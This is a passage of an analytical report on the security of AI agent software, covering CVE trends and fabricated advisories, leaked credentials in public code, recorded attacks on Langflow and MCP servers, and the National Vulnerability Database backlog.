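Mythos cannot explain the whole jump. Reports on GitHub had already quadrupled before it was announced, and Epoch AI notes that greater interest in looking for bugs may have contributed along with better tools. About half of the 21 took part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to the model. They probably had better tools than a volunteer who maintains an MCP server. Epoch AI's sample is therefore better evidence of what a well-equipped search can find than of the average increase in search effort.

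### Invented records

Epoch AI's first analysis, which covered June, left out unknown reporters, and a case in late July showed why that was wise. Someone used a new GitHub repository to publish a batch of advisories, many of them about SQLite, a small database engine built into a vast number of programs. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reports that the security company JFrog audited 55 of the advisories and found that 54 were entirely made up, while the other described a real bug but had unverified details.

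Berger's team checked six of the SQLite advisories by comparing each claim with the source code, building the named versions of SQLite and running the supplied test cases. None of the test cases caused the failure it was supposed to. One advisory attributed the flaw to a function that SQLite's developers had not yet written when the named version was released. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that was only 2,706 lines long.

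These mistakes are easy to spot in the code, but the official databases had accepted some of the claims. Two of the six had severity scores of 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat gave one of those two a 10.0 and lowered it to 7.6 the next day.

One contributor to the SQLite User Forum (2026) complained that MITRE accepts a CVE from anybody without validation but requires validation to remove one. However, MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch of reports on 31 July, the same week that some of the records appeared (Coopersmith, 2026, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*). Coopersmith adds that MITRE and most others who assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's software rely on the honour system, often because they lack the money or equipment to reproduce each bug.

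Fifty-four false records would barely affect the total for a month with more than 10,000. But agent software is a much smaller field, and 54 is more than twice the number of MCP records that He and colleagues found in 14 months. One account could make MCP vulnerabilities appear to surge in a single quarter, and a researcher who downloaded the catalogue before MITRE cleaned it up would have no warning that the records were false. When a tally is small, someone therefore needs to check each record against the code, or at least confirm that the maintainers acknowledge the flaw.

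### Agent software's share of the records

Because the effort spent looking for flaws has risen almost everywhere, agent software's share of all CVE records is a better indicator than the raw count. That share rises only if agent software gains more flaws than other software or receives a larger part of the search effort.

Girnus and colleagues' data give a share for the two years before the surge:

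| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CVE records | 40,844 | 48,164 | 18% |
| AI-related records | 1,583 | 2,130 | 35% |
| Agentic AI records | 74 | 263 | 255% |
| Agentic AI as a share of all records | 0.18% | 0.55% | 201% |

The share of vulnerability records that concern agent software tripled in a year. Growth in the catalogue as a whole accounts for only about an eighth of the increase in the number of agent records, measured on a logarithmic scale. The broader AI category would be a poor substitute for the agent category, since about half of its records from 2018 to 2025 concern graphics processors and their drivers.

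The share almost certainly rose again in 2026. There is no count for that year by the same method, but OpenClaw's records allow a rough check. At the 2025 share of 0.55%, about 550 of the first 100,000 records of 2026 would concern agentic AI. Radical Notion counted 680 for OpenClaw alone, probably before the total had reached 100,000. With the narrower count of 401, other agent software would have to supply about 150 more records to match the 2025 share. It very likely did, because it accounted for all 263 records in the 2025 total, and OpenClaw only became popular in January 2026.

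AI's share of all CVEs corrects for search effort only if that effort rose equally everywhere, and it didn't. OpenClaw became the most-starred project on GitHub within weeks, so it attracted far more attention than most software of its age. In 2021, AI's share jumped from 0.98% to 2.42%, which Girnus and colleagues attribute to Google's audit of its machine-learning framework TensorFlow. They call the 2025 rise structural because it was spread across several kinds of AI software. But the 2026 surge on GitHub was also spread across many projects, and it was largely due to more searching.

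Agent software's share of vulnerability records can also understate the growth in its flaws, if search effort rose more for established software. The Chrome and Firefox teams had early access to some of the best bug-finding models, but most small MCP projects did not. If that difference made search effort rise more for established software, subtracting Epoch AI's fivefold increase from the growth in agent records would overcorrect.

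In a direct test, one team could take a fixed sample of agent projects and a sample of ordinary web projects of similar age, size and popularity, then have the same AI model search each project for flaws with the same amount of computing time. People would have to check the findings and note when the developers introduced each flaw. If the agent projects had more flaws per project, that would show their code is worse, and repeating the test on new samples every six months would show whether the gap was widening. Multiplying the flaws per project by the number of projects in use each time would give a growth rate that doesn't depend on how many people happened to be looking. That rate can't be calculated from the CVE catalogue, but the threefold rise in 2025, before most of the surge in AI-assisted searching, is fairly good evidence that flaws in agent software were growing faster than flaws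 in software generally.

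## Leaked credentials

A working password or key is one of the easiest ways into an agent's tools, but CVE records don't cover it. Security companies measure this part of the attack surface by searching public code for leaked secrets.

### Why agents need so many keys

An MCP server that connects an agent to a calendar, database or cloud account usually has to log in to it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials. Of the servers, 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, which often work until somebody revokes them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions.

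*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that MCP has supported OAuth since March 2025, but many of the services that MCP servers connect to don't, so users have to supply a long-lived key. Most servers receive the key when they start, often from a plain-text configuration file. On macOS, any user or program on the machine could read the configuration file of Anthropic's Claude Desktop. Some users type keys into the chat instead, and the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf saved conversations in logs that any user or program could also read.

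A key in a local file becomes a public leak when a developer uploads the file with the rest of a project. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that setup instructions for popular MCP servers often show the key written directly into the configuration file, which encourages developers to store it there. GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing secrets, and its annual count is the longest-running series on leaks in public code.

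### How a scanner finds a secret

A scanner first looks for text that resembles a secret. Many providers give their keys a fixed prefix or structure, so a scanner can recognise them with few errors. Ordinary passwords and private keys lack such a marker, so "generic" detectors rely on how random the text looks and what surrounds it. These detectors raise many false alarms, as pattern matching did in Kraishan's registry census. GitGuardian removes most of them with a machine-learning filter and reports a resulting precision of about 99% in internal tests.

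Where possible, the scanner then tries the key on the service that issued it, and a key that works is a danger. An unconfirmed key may also be dangerous, because some services offer no way to test keys and a database password may work only from inside a company's network. The number of confirmed keys is therefore a minimum for the number of leaked keys that work.

### More leaks, but fewer per commit

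GitGuardian scans commits, the saved batches of changes that developers upload to GitHub. The last column below divides the growth in secrets by the growth in commits:

| | 2025 | Change from 2024 | Change per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commits | 1.94 billion | +42.7% | |
| New secrets | 28.65 million | +34% | −6% |
| Secrets for AI services | 1,275,105 | +81% | +27% |
| Secrets in MCP configuration files | 24,008 | no useful earlier year | |

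New leaked secrets of all kinds grew by 34% and commits by 42.7%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6% (1.34 ÷ 1.427 ≈ 0.94) in a record year for leaks. As with flaws per server, the total is the better measure of exposure, since an attacker searching GitHub had a third more new keys to find. The rate per commit better reflects carelessness, though imperfectly, because splitting the same work into more commits lowers the rate without removing any keys. The number of active developers grew by 33%, so secrets per developer hardly changed.

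The 34% increase is calculated from a revised figure for 2024. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2025* (2025) counted 23.8 million secrets for that year. GitGuardian later ran its improved filter over all its data back to 2021, and SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* gives the 2024 total as about 21 million. The increase would be only about 20% against the original figure, but the revised comparison is better because it applies the same filter to both years.

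The 81% rise in secrets for AI services is less certain. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and acknowledges that they now attribute to a named provider some keys it might previously have counted as generic, so part of the rise could be relabelling. GitGuardian also reports that AI services made up 3.4% of the secrets its provider-specific detectors found. That would be only about 540,000, and the report doesn't explain why this is lower than its total for AI services. But some of the growth must be real, because GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, about a fifth of the increase, and DeepSeek had few users before 2025.

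At face value, leaked secrets for AI services doubled in about 14 months, and all leaked secrets doubled in about 28. Many of the AI keys have nothing to do with agents, since a chatbot that a student builds for homework also needs a key.

Secrets in MCP configuration files are more clearly linked to agents. GitGuardian found 24,008 of them, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when tested. MCP was too new in 2024 for a useful comparison with that year. The monthly count peaked in August 2025 and stayed high for the rest of the year. These files held less than 0.1% of all the secrets GitGuardian found, though agents' keys also leak from other kinds of files.

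*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that GitGuardian's totals are a vendor's measurements, not a census, because they depend on its detectors, definition of a secret and handling of duplicates. Using its own counting rules, GitHub reported more than 39 million leaked secrets for 2024, nearly twice GitGuardian's revised figure, though GitHub's count may not be limited to public commits.

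Both counts miss most of the places where agents keep keys. GitGuardian analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware stole from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. On average, each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an agent skill can also contain a key in its written instructions or print one into the text the model reads, and that existing detectors don't cover either case.

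### Does Claude Code leak more secrets?

GitGuardian's most quoted finding is that commits co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a secret-leak rate of 3.2% in 2025, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. GitGuardian identifies these commits by a line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author. The rates seem to be secrets per hundred commits, since 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion public commits is also about 1.5%. If so, a commit that leaks five keys counts five times.

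The yearly rate of 3.2% does not fit GitGuardian's monthly data, which peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fall to 13 in December. GitGuardian says Claude Code contributed to 0.4% of the year's commits, or about 7.8 million, including 2.16 million in December. Even if every earlier month had matched August's rate, the average for the year would have been about 2.6%. GitGuardian must have counted the yearly and monthly rates differently.

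By December, the leak rate for Claude Code commits had fallen to the rate for human commits. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in late September, or to changes in how people used the tool. But the rate apparently started falling before the release. Claude Code also grew from 22 commits in January to millions by the end of the year, so its December users were mostly different people from its spring users.

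Commit size could explain much of the gap. From April, Claude Code commits contained about twice as many lines as the others, so twice as many secrets per commit means roughly the same number per line. The differences in size and leaks had both disappeared by the end of the year. Academic studies disagree about whether AI commits are larger. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, found a median of 60 changed lines for Claude Code commits and 21 for human ones in 1,226 established projects, whereas *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI were smaller. The result may depend on which tools a study covers and how it identifies their commits.

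The type of project also matters. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that projects tend to adopt coding agents either at the very start or after years of development. Developers are most likely to paste in a key when they first connect a new project to its database and other services. Beginners may also use agents more and know less about protecting keys. GitGuardian's comparison does not adjust for project age or developer experience.

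GitGuardian's baseline of human commits includes an unknown number that an agent helped write, because users can remove the line that names Claude and some other agents leave almost no trace in commits. If those commits leak credentials more often than purely human ones, the true gap is wider than the reported one. Researchers can't easily filter them out, since only about a third of the commits flagged by Horikawa and colleagues' best detector were labelled as an agent's work.

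GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide what to accept and upload. A fairer test would follow the same developers on the same projects with and without an agent, and count secrets per line. Claude Code commits accounted for only 0.9% of the secrets leaked in 2025. If they had leaked secrets at the average rate, the total would have been about half a percent lower.

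The share of commits attributed to AI has probably grown since then. Khosravani and Mockus found that, in projects with at least one such commit, these commits rose from 1.6% of activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

### Keys in saved approvals

One kind of leak comes from Claude Code's design. Users can permanently approve a new command that Claude Code proposes to run. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that Claude Code then saves the exact command in a settings file inside the project folder. If the command contains a password, so does the file, and a developer who publishes the folder may publish the password too.

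Lakera, an AI security company, looked for these files in about 46,500 npm packages. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), it found 428 files, and 33 of them (about one in 13) contained working credentials.

In November 2026, another security company, Apiiro, published a larger search of GitHub. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that 1,122 of 104,185 public settings files (1.1%) held a total of 1,379 secrets. Apiiro found another 1,160 in older versions of projects, shared settings and saved conversations. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets, but only IT Post's figures add up to Apiiro's total of 2,539. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, so its 1.1% is not directly comparable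 with Lakera's one in 13.

The files grow with use, and larger files are more likely to contain secrets. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Leaks could therefore increase even if Claude Code stopped gaining users. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with newer models, and of the 16 coding agents it examined, only Claude Code saved the full command by default. Changing how the program stores approvals could fix this, but a better model alone would not. The head of Claude Code said in November that Anthropic was considering a way to strip out secrets.

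### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian's annual totals are a flow, whereas attackers can use any key that still works, whenever it leaked. To see how long keys last, GitGuardian retests those that it confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. If they keep disappearing at that pace, half of the remaining keys will still work after

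1 year × ln 2 ÷ ln(70/64) ≈ 7.7 years

Because keys last this long, the number of working leaked keys can keep growing for years after the number of new leaks levels off. The sample probably overstates how long a typical key lasts, because it excludes keys that their owners cancelled before GitGuardian first tested them.

Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* cites a much shorter time, a median of 94 days to fix a leaked secret, from Verizon's 2025 data breach report. Both figures can be right if Verizon's median covers only leaks that somebody eventually fixed.

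*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), from a second vendor, Truffle Security, describes a search of 224 million public repositories in a snapshot that ended in August 2025. In July 2026, the company, which makes a secret scanner, tested the keys it had found, and 543,699 still worked. Half had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. Mascellino's *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (September 2026) reports that GitGuardian found 474 working keys for GitHub apps, some with administrator access.

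Truffle Security also says that leaks have never been denser, but its data can't show whether developers are leaking more keys per file. It found 9.54 working keys per million files last changed in 2022 and 11.62 for the first seven months of 2025. This rise seems to contradict GitGuardian's falling rate per commit, but the owners of the 2022 keys had about three more years to cancel them before the test. If 64% of those keys still worked, as GitGuardian's retests suggest, the original 2022 density was about 14.9 per million files. The original 2025 density was higher than that only if fewer than 78% of that year's keys still worked when tested.

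Its data do show the limits of GitHub's push protection, which blocks uploads containing keys it recognises and has been on by default for public repositories since February 2024. Push protection roughly halved the rate at which those keys reach public code, but 51.8% of the working keys were of types it doesn't block by default.

Academic studies confirm that credential leaks are a real problem, but they don't provide an independent growth rate. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) was the first large study of leaks on GitHub and scanned new commits for nearly six months. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) examined live websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. There is also no annual total for 2026 yet. *GitGuardian Agents Analysis* (McDaniel, October 2026) still quotes GitGuardian's figure for 2025.

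Old leaked keys are a greater risk now that AI agents can search for them. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November. Within five minutes of starting to search GitHub, an attacker's agent had found a leaked secret and begun taking data from a company's cloud key store. The article concludes that the time between a leak and its first abuse has shrunk, but this case doesn't measure that time, because the secret may have been public for years before the search.

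## Recorded attacks on agent software

Open servers and leaked keys cause harm only when someone exploits them. Evidence of attacks on agent software comes mainly from decoy servers and lists of exploited vulnerabilities. Both show much more activity in 2026 than in 2025, but more people were also looking for attacks, which may explain part of the increase.

### How researchers record attacks

VulnCheck's decoy servers, or honeypots, run real copies of vulnerable software and log what intruders do. Ordinary users have no reason to visit a decoy, so nearly everything it receives is a scan or an attack. But a decoy can only record attacks on the software it runs, which VulnCheck has to choose beforehand. For example, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of Langflow because its team saw that attackers might target it (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, *Same Target, Different Playbooks*).

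Lists of exploited vulnerabilities combine evidence from decoys, software vendors and investigators of real break-ins. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers used it on one machine or on thousands, so the lists measure the variety of flaws in use, not the number of victims. Their contents also depend on which organisations report flaws. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), Patchstack and Wordfence, two firms that specialise in WordPress security, were the first to report 90 of the 495 flaws VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 against its own decoys, and CISA had put only 12 of those 61 on its list.

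The recorded date of a first attack depends on who is observing. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a Langflow flaw that lets outsiders read the server's files. CrowdSec, a security company, activated a detection rule for the flaw on 3 August 2026 and saw the first attempt to exploit it on 19 August. VulnCheck had already listed the flaw as exploited on 11 August. CrowdSec would probably have missed any attack in July, before its rule was active.

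### Exploited flaws in AI products

Of VulnCheck's 495 newly exploited flaws, 28 (5.7%) were in AI products. A growth rate also needs an earlier figure, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives one for 2025:

| | 2025 (12 months) | First half of 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All newly exploited flaws | 884 | 495 | +12% |
| In AI products | 14 | 28 | +300% |
| In content management systems | 163 | about 165 | about +100% |

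The monthly rate for AI products rose from 1.2 to 4.7. The midpoints of the two periods are nine months apart, so

T = 9 × ln 2 ÷ ln 4 = 4.5 months

Counts this small vary a lot by chance, so the true increase could plausibly be from twofold to eightfold, which means a doubling time of three to nine months.

VulnCheck also changed its sources between the two periods, adding CrowdSec during 2025 and its own decoys that October. The decoys recorded attacks on 10 of the 28 AI flaws (36%) and 51 of the other 467 (11%), so VulnCheck may be watching AI products more closely than other software. Excluding those 10 AI flaws would leave 18, and the monthly rate would still be 2.6 times that of 2025.

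The size of the increase also depends on how flaws are classified. The 2025 study put 129 flaws in a separate category for open-source software, and many AI products are open source. If ten of those 129 were in AI products, the increase would be a little over twofold instead of fourfold.

Seven of the 28 flaws are in Langflow, and the rest are in at least 16 other products, including n8n, LiteLLM, OpenClaw and MCPJam Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers. Without Langflow, the rate would still have roughly tripled. The category also includes programs such as Ollama, which runs language models and is not an agent tool, so fewer than 28 of the flaws are in agent tools.

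Exploitation of AI products seems to have grown about as fast as the number of known flaws in them. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software from January 2025 to August 2026, and that more than 1,500 of them became public in 2026. The monthly count therefore rose about fourfold, from at most 48 in 2025 to at least 187 in 2026. Half of the 2026 flaws were in agent frameworks such as Langflow and Flowise. Google and VulnCheck may define AI software differently, so the close match between their figures may be partly luck.

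### Exploitation of software in general

Across all software, exploitation grew much more slowly than disclosure. VulnCheck added 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVE records rose by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new records fell to 1.4% from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

Even the 10% depends heavily on one category. Content management systems, mainly WordPress plugins, had about as many newly exploited flaws in six months as in all of 2025. Outside that category, the monthly rate was about 8% lower than in 2025. Attackers may have moved towards websites, or the firms that watch WordPress may have reported more of what they saw.

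VulnCheck also found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with its figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. It concludes that early exploitation is steady. But its breakdown by delay shows that exploitation on or before the day of publication fell slightly, while exploitation in the month afterwards rose sharply:

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (12 months) | First half of 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
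|---|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 256 | 116 | −9% |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 | 75 | +88% |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 | 156 | +37% |
| More than a year | 320 | 148 | −8% |

Many of the flaws in the top row were discovered because attackers were already using them, so their number has little to do with how many flaws researchers disclose. The second row is a better measure of how attackers respond to new disclosures. It nearly doubled, growing faster than the number of CVE records. VulnCheck doesn't give numerical delays for each category, so some of that increase may come from the extra WordPress reports.

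The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, but this doesn't show that attackers are working faster. When researchers publish many more flaws, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers are recent, so the median can fall even if attackers take as long as before to exploit any particular flaw.

The Zero Day Clock project claims a more dramatic fall in the median time to attack, from 771 days in 2018 to a matter of hours in 2024. If the project groups flaws by year of publication, much of the fall is an artifact of that grouping. Flaws from 2018 have had eight years to be attacked, while most of the late attacks on flaws from 2024 have not happened yet.

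Attackers don't seem to exploit flaws that AI helped to find more often than other flaws. VulnCheck combined two lists with 1,061 such flaws in all kinds of software and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. It compares this with an overall ratio of 1.4%, but that ratio includes old flaws that attackers only recently started exploiting. *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) gives a fairer comparison, since it reports that attackers had exploited 422 of the 40,085 CVEs with 2025 numbers, or 1.1%, by the end of that year. With only 14 cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

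There is some reason to expect the 1.3% to rise. Google found that half of the flaws it attributed to AI discovery let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Attackers exploited one of them, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, within four days of its disclosure.

### Why Google's list is shorter

Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's list for 2025 is about seven times as long as Google's, partly because the two use different counting rules. According to Greig, Google counts flaws that became public and were exploited within the same period, while VulnCheck includes old flaws if the first evidence of exploitation is new.

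Limiting VulnCheck's list to CVEs with 2025 numbers cuts it from 884 entries to 422, still more than three times Google's total. The remaining difference probably comes from their sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group based its study of 2025 attacks on its own research and on public reports it considered reliable. VulnCheck draws on more than 500 sources, some of which specialise in small website plugins. It sells this kind of data and benefits from a longer list, but the extra entries are also useful to people who run those plugins.

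The two lists also differ in growth. Google's monthly rate rose by 67%, from 10.6 to 17.6, while VulnCheck's rose by 12%. Google's high-risk category went from 28 flaws in 2025 to 75 in eight months, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate. Google's total may be growing faster because attackers are using more serious flaws in major products, which would barely affect VulnCheck's total because its list is full of minor plugins. Google may also have become better at detecting attacks.

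Google attributes most of the growth to n-days, flaws that were already public and had a patch when attackers used them. Zero-days, which attackers use before a patch exists, rose from 8 to 11 a month. That leaves n-days rising from about 3 to about 7, just over half of the total increase. The researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into working attacks. The counts are consistent with this but don't confirm it.

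### Langflow

Before 2026, VulnCheck knew of one Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited. By 11 August 2026 it had listed 11 more. Langflow is an attractive target because many copies are open to the internet, and they often hold keys for AI services, cloud accounts and databases.

The fastest documented attack targeted a flaw in Langflow that its maintainers disclosed in a GitHub advisory on 17 March. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the flaw let anyone run code on an exposed server without logging in. Sysdig, which sells intrusion detection software, set up decoys in several regions within hours of the advisory. The first attempt came about 20 hours after the advisory. No public attack code existed, so the attackers probably worked from the advisory itself.

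Sysdig recorded attacks from six IP addresses in 48 hours. Four sent identical code within 35 minutes and probably belonged to one operator. The other two shared a control server, so the six addresses may represent only two attackers. The first four only checked whether the attack worked, while the other two looked for credentials. One of those two copied the attacked server's settings and files containing secrets.

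VulnCheck's decoys recorded longer break-ins. One intruder entered in May, installed remote-control software and ran a program that collected credentials. Another had entered a month earlier through the flaw that attackers were already exploiting in 2025. That intruder later installed a cryptocurrency miner, switched off the system's audit log and used the server to look for other targets. VulnCheck has counted more than 15,000 successful attacks on its Langflow decoys using three of the flaws, but it hasn't said how many attackers were responsible. It also found hundreds of real Langflow servers that were still vulnerable. Sysdig and VulnCheck describe thefts from decoys, which show what attackers wanted but not how many operators lost anything.

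Other Langflow flaws went months without a recorded attack. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) made one public on 9 January, after reporting it to the vendor the previous July. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could be exploited without a login. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) dates the first observed attack to 29 August, 232 days after disclosure. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reports that VulnCheck then saw more than 360 attempts within days, many of them aimed at finding keys. The 232 days are an upper limit on the time to first attack, because earlier attacks could have gone unnoticed.

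Some attacks go unnoticed, even by the people running the decoys. The intruder in VulnCheck's decoy had control of it by 20 May, but VulnCheck did not investigate the server and list the flaw until 8 June, 19 days later. CISA's list is slower still. By late August it had six of the 12 Langflow flaws, which it had added between 0 and 157 days after VulnCheck. A chart of Langflow attacks by listing date would therefore look quite different depending on which list it used.

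Attacks on Langflow have continued. In October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported active attempts to exploit a critical flaw in the software.

### Scans for MCP servers and agents' files

Attackers can search for open MCP servers and stray credential files without exploiting a vulnerability that has a CVE number, so lists of exploited vulnerabilities miss these searches. Two diaries from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects attack logs from volunteers, describe some of them.

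*Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) describes a sensor that began receiving requests for the settings and credential files of OpenClaw, Claude and other AI tools on 10 March 2026. By 13 April it had recorded 52 requests, all from one address. That address also seemed to be the only source of such requests across the centre's whole sensor network.

By July the searches were more widespread. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from a small web server that ran no AI software. About 200 requests probed for MCP servers, language models or files belonging to AI tools. Forty-nine addresses sent valid MCP greetings, more than sent any other type of scan in the logs.

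The rise from one address to 49 can't be read as a growth rate because the two counts used different methods. Bruneau searched the logs for the names of AI products, which would have missed a plain MCP greeting, while the later count covered addresses that sent such a greeting. Some of the 49 may have belonged to researchers, because Censys had been sending MCP greetings across the internet since April. Requests for credential files are less likely to be innocent. The safest conclusion is that, by mid-2026, an operator who put an MCP server online without a login could expect strangers to find it, even if no directory listed it.

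### Limited capacity or a long delay

Disclosures have grown much faster than recorded exploitation, and there are two common explanations. One is that attackers have limited time and people and already have more usable flaws than they need, so a doubling of disclosures would make little difference to them. The other is that exploitation comes later than disclosure, so most attacks on the flaws disclosed in 2026 have not happened yet or have not been discovered.

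Delay must explain part of the gap. In the first half of 2026, 61% of the flaws VulnCheck added had been public for more than a month, and 30% for more than a year. CVE disclosures reached 10,000 a month only in July, after VulnCheck's study period ended. VulnCheck says it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up.

A strict limit on attackers' capacity fits the data less well. VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited 1 to 31 days after publication nearly doubled, and Google's count of exploited n-days more than doubled, so attackers evidently could take on more new flaws. They may still ignore most of what researchers publish, because many flaws are in obscure products or are hard to use. Exploitation would then keep growing more slowly than disclosure, but at a rate that depends on how many good targets appear rather than how many attackers there are.

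A test would follow the flaws published in each month for the same length of time, using the same sources. Google's monthly count of disclosures doubled between January and August 2026. If delay is the whole explanation, attackers should exploit about twice as many August flaws as January flaws within 12 months of publication. If capacity is the limit, they should exploit about the same number from each month. The numbers could also be similar because the additional flaws were less useful to attackers, so the test would have to compare flaws of similar severity and product type.

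Researchers could run an unchanged set of decoys for a year, half with agent tools and half with ordinary web applications of similar popularity. If attackers had limited capacity, attacks on the web applications would fall as attacks on the agent tools rose. If attacks on both rose together, attackers would have capacity to spare, and each new agent framework would add to the total number of attacks.

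## Whether public vulnerability databases keep up

Defenders have limited capacity as well. Before a company can act on a new flaw, somebody has to check the report, judge how severe it is and work out which products it affects. Security teams call this work triage, and it behaves like a queue:

next month's backlog = this month's backlog + arrivals − completions

NIST has had two problems keeping up with the enrichment of CVE records in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). At times, analysts have completed fewer records than arrived, so the backlog grew. For example, if 1,000 records arrive each month and analysts complete 900, the backlog grows by 100 a month. At other times, analysts have only matched the arrivals, which left the existing backlog in place.

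### How the backlog formed

The NVD generally kept up until 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the backlog that followed to a lapsed contract. NIST relied on one contractor for nearly all enrichment, and that contractor lost its eligibility when a larger company bought it. When the contract lapsed in February 2024, enrichment almost stopped. CISA had also ended the funding that supplied about half of the NVD's budget. NIST signed a new contract in May but had no fully trained team until November.

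The backlog therefore began because NIST completed far fewer records, not because arrivals jumped. It stood at about 13,000 records in June 2024, when NIST promised to clear it by the end of September. The inspector general calculated that NIST would have to complete 6,200 records a month to do so. By the end of 2025, NIST had not completed more than 5,000 in any month, and the inspector general estimated that even a fully trained team doing nothing else could have completed only about 5,300.

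Rising arrivals then kept the backlog from clearing. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, which means they doubled about every 2.7 years. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. vexgen, an automated report that uses the NVD's own dashboard, gave averages of 134.93 new records and 116.04 completed analyses a day. With 42 days of 2025 left, it projected the year-end backlog:

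26,516 + 42 × (134.93 − 116.04) ≈ 27,309

The inspector general later put the backlog at over 27,000 records. NIST was completing 86% of the records it received, so the backlog was growing by almost 7,000 a year.

VulnCheck's estimate of NIST's output is much lower, at about 14,000, or 32%, of the records with 2025 CVE numbers, according to The Hacker News. Work on the existing backlog can't explain the whole difference. If the backlog grew by 7,000 during 2025, it started the year at about 20,000, so at least 22,000 of the 42,000 analyses must have covered new arrivals. Some of those arrivals had older CVE numbers, and VulnCheck may also define enrichment more strictly.

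### The rule of 15 April 2026

Submissions to the National Vulnerability Database were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In April, NIST, which runs the database, limited routine enrichment to known exploited flaws and flaws in critical software or software used by the federal government. It set a goal of enriching known exploited flaws within one business day. The Commerce Department's inspector general had checked 226 such flaws from 2024 and 2025 and found that NIST had not enriched 34% of them that quickly.

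NIST also moved backlogged records from before 1 March to "Not Scheduled". jericho.blog's *NVD Gives Up* (2026) recorded the dashboard on either side of the change:

| | 14 April | 15 April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awaiting analysis or enrichment | 32,495 | 3,255 | −29,240 |
| Deferred, renamed Not Scheduled | 94,546 | 123,755 | +29,209 |

NIST's official backlog shrank by 90% overnight because about 29,000 records received a new label, so its size since that date no longer measures NIST's capacity. In the months before, the backlog had been growing at about twice its average rate since mid-2024.

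The dashboard's "Not Scheduled" count then fell to 46,788 by 7 May, mostly in steps of just under 20,000. jericho.blog's *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (2026) accuses NIST of hiding the missing 76,967 records. However, NIST said in its announcement that it would move all the records it had deferred in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment" in batches, and the blog left that category out of its analysis. The similar-sized steps look like batches, and the total is smaller than the 94,546 deferred records, as this explanation requires. But these records had only changed category again, so the fall is not evidence of new analysis.

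### The smaller queue

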